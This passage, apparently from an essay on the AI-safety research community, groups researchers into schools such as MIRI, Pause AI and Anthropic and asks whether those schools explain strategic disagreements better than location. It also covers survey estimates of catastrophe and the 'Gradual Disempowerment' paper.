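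The spread of answers is a problem for the critic, however. If most of the respondents belonged to one school, its members' estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from 5% to 95%, so knowing that somebody belongs to it would tell you little about how worried they are. People who expected advanced AI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but timing accounts for only about 6% of the variation (a correlation of −0.25). Timing was a better guide to priorities. Those who expected such AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

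### Schools that cross the Atlantic

Another commenter named five further schools that care about existential risk, and an attendee guessed that two or three of them were decently represented at the event. Some have an obvious centre, but none fits neatly into one country:

- **MIRI.** Its leaders in Berkeley expect superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop it. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, is in London.
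- **Pause AI.** The movement began in the Netherlands and has separate British and American groups.
- **Academic machine learning.** Its members work in universities in both countries, and in Canada.
- **Multi-agent and sociopolitical safety.** The commenter admitted that this school is not yet well defined. Its concerns include how many AI systems and institutions affect each other.
- **Anthropic.** The commenter thought people around the company were more favourable to racing ahead in AI than the Constellation circle, though without a single coherent philosophy. This is the most Californian of the five.

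These schools seem to explain disagreements about strategy much better than location does. A MIRI researcher and an Anthropic researcher can live a few miles apart and disagree about whether anyone should be building the next model. The MIRI researcher would find more agreement at ControlAI in London, 5,000 miles away.

Part of this is true by definition, because people sort researchers into schools by their beliefs. A fairer test would group researchers by something other than their opinions, such as their supervisor, and then check whether that or their city better predicted their views.

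Research on multi-agent and sociopolitical safety may be stronger in Europe than in California. One of its best-known papers, "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), argues that people could lose control without any AI trying to seize it, as companies and governments come to need human workers and voters less. Ammann, who now leads Safeguarded AI, co-wrote it with five others. The programme's new thesis has a strand on how institutions that rely on AI can stay accountable to people, so some British public money now supports this way of thinking.

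The safety engineers at York have the strongest claim to be a British school, but they aren't on the commenter's list. They have their own literature and six decades of experience with nuclear plants and aircraft. Yet they seem to have had less influence on Britain's own AISI than Clymer's framework has.
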